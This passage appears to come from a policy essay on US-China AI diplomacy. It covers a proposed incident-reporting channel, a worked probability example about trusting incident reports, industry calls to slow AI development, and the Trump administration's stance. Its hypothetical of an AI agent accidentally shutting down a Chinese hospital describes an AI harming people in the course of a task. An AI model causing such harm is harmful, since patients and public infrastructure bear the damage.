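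Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident, and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

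Chan's example shows why the content of a message would matter. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance the American government intended it. They also think American officials would report a real accident 90% of the time, and would falsely claim an accident after 60% of deliberate attacks. A message should lower their estimate only from 30% to about 22%, because a guilty government might well send the same one. If the message came with technical records that an attacker could fake only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 5%. If no message came, the estimate would rise to about 63%.

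A channel that carries only assurances would therefore do little to calm a crisis, and once it exists, a late call could make the crisis worse. But records detailed enough to convince the other side might also reveal how the system works or where its defences are weak. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information.

The arrangement is not even a loose federation, because the parties have no common rules that either could break. They remain in Kant's state of nature, though a working communication channel could make them less likely to fight over an accident. The channel would not prevent a breakout, since a government that had decided to race would have no reason to report it.

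Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The report does not make clear whether the November exchange had taken place.

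### Calls from the companies to slow down

In September 2026, some of the strongest calls for a slower pace came from inside the AI industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The same month, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. In October, current and former employees of AI companies spoke about the risks at a New York City Council hearing.

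Such warnings could change how governments see the technology. Companies usually have reason to play down the dangers of their products, so officials may take an executive more seriously when he asks for a slower race. But a Chinese official deciding whether to trust the United States also needs to know what the American government will do, and an essay by a chief executive is weak evidence of that. The official may suspect that a company in the lead wants to stop others from catching up, just as the people Sullivan spoke to suspected that this was the aim of American diplomacy.

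President Trump's statements give the official stronger evidence. Arab48 reports that before the September summit he opposed new rules that might slow AI down, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary. The day after the White House announced the dialogue, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA adds that he does not want to share the American lead with China. Some American companies favour restraint, but the president does not, so a foreign government would be unwise to expect it on the strength of the companies' views.

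The government has also punished a company for restricting the use of its AI. Hasib and Eko describe how Amodei asked the Department of War not to use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and by cancelling contracts. A federal court in California issued an injunction against the government. The case shows that American courts can protect a company that refuses certain work, but that a company's restraint may not reflect American policy.

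The calls grew louder in the weeks before the September announcement and may have made it easier for both leaders to agree. But the calls did not start the diplomacy, because American and Chinese officials had been discussing a channel since at least May. The Los Angeles Times attributes those discussions to alarm about Mythos. Neither government has offered to slow its own developers in response to the calls.

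Company pledges bind only the companies that make them, not states, and a company can drop its pledge if a competitor moves ahead or its investors object. China has no right to check whether Anthropic keeps its pledges, and it can't hold any government responsible if Anthropic breaks them. In 2023 a group of AI experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on.

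The pledges could still make a later treaty easier. Outside evaluators working in American laboratories would learn which tests reveal dangerous abilities and how much access they need, and negotiators could use that knowledge. But Washington would change what China expects of the United States only if it legally required every American developer to undergo such evaluations and gave Beijing a way to confirm that they take place. China could then rely on an obligation of the American government, and the United States could ask for the same in return.
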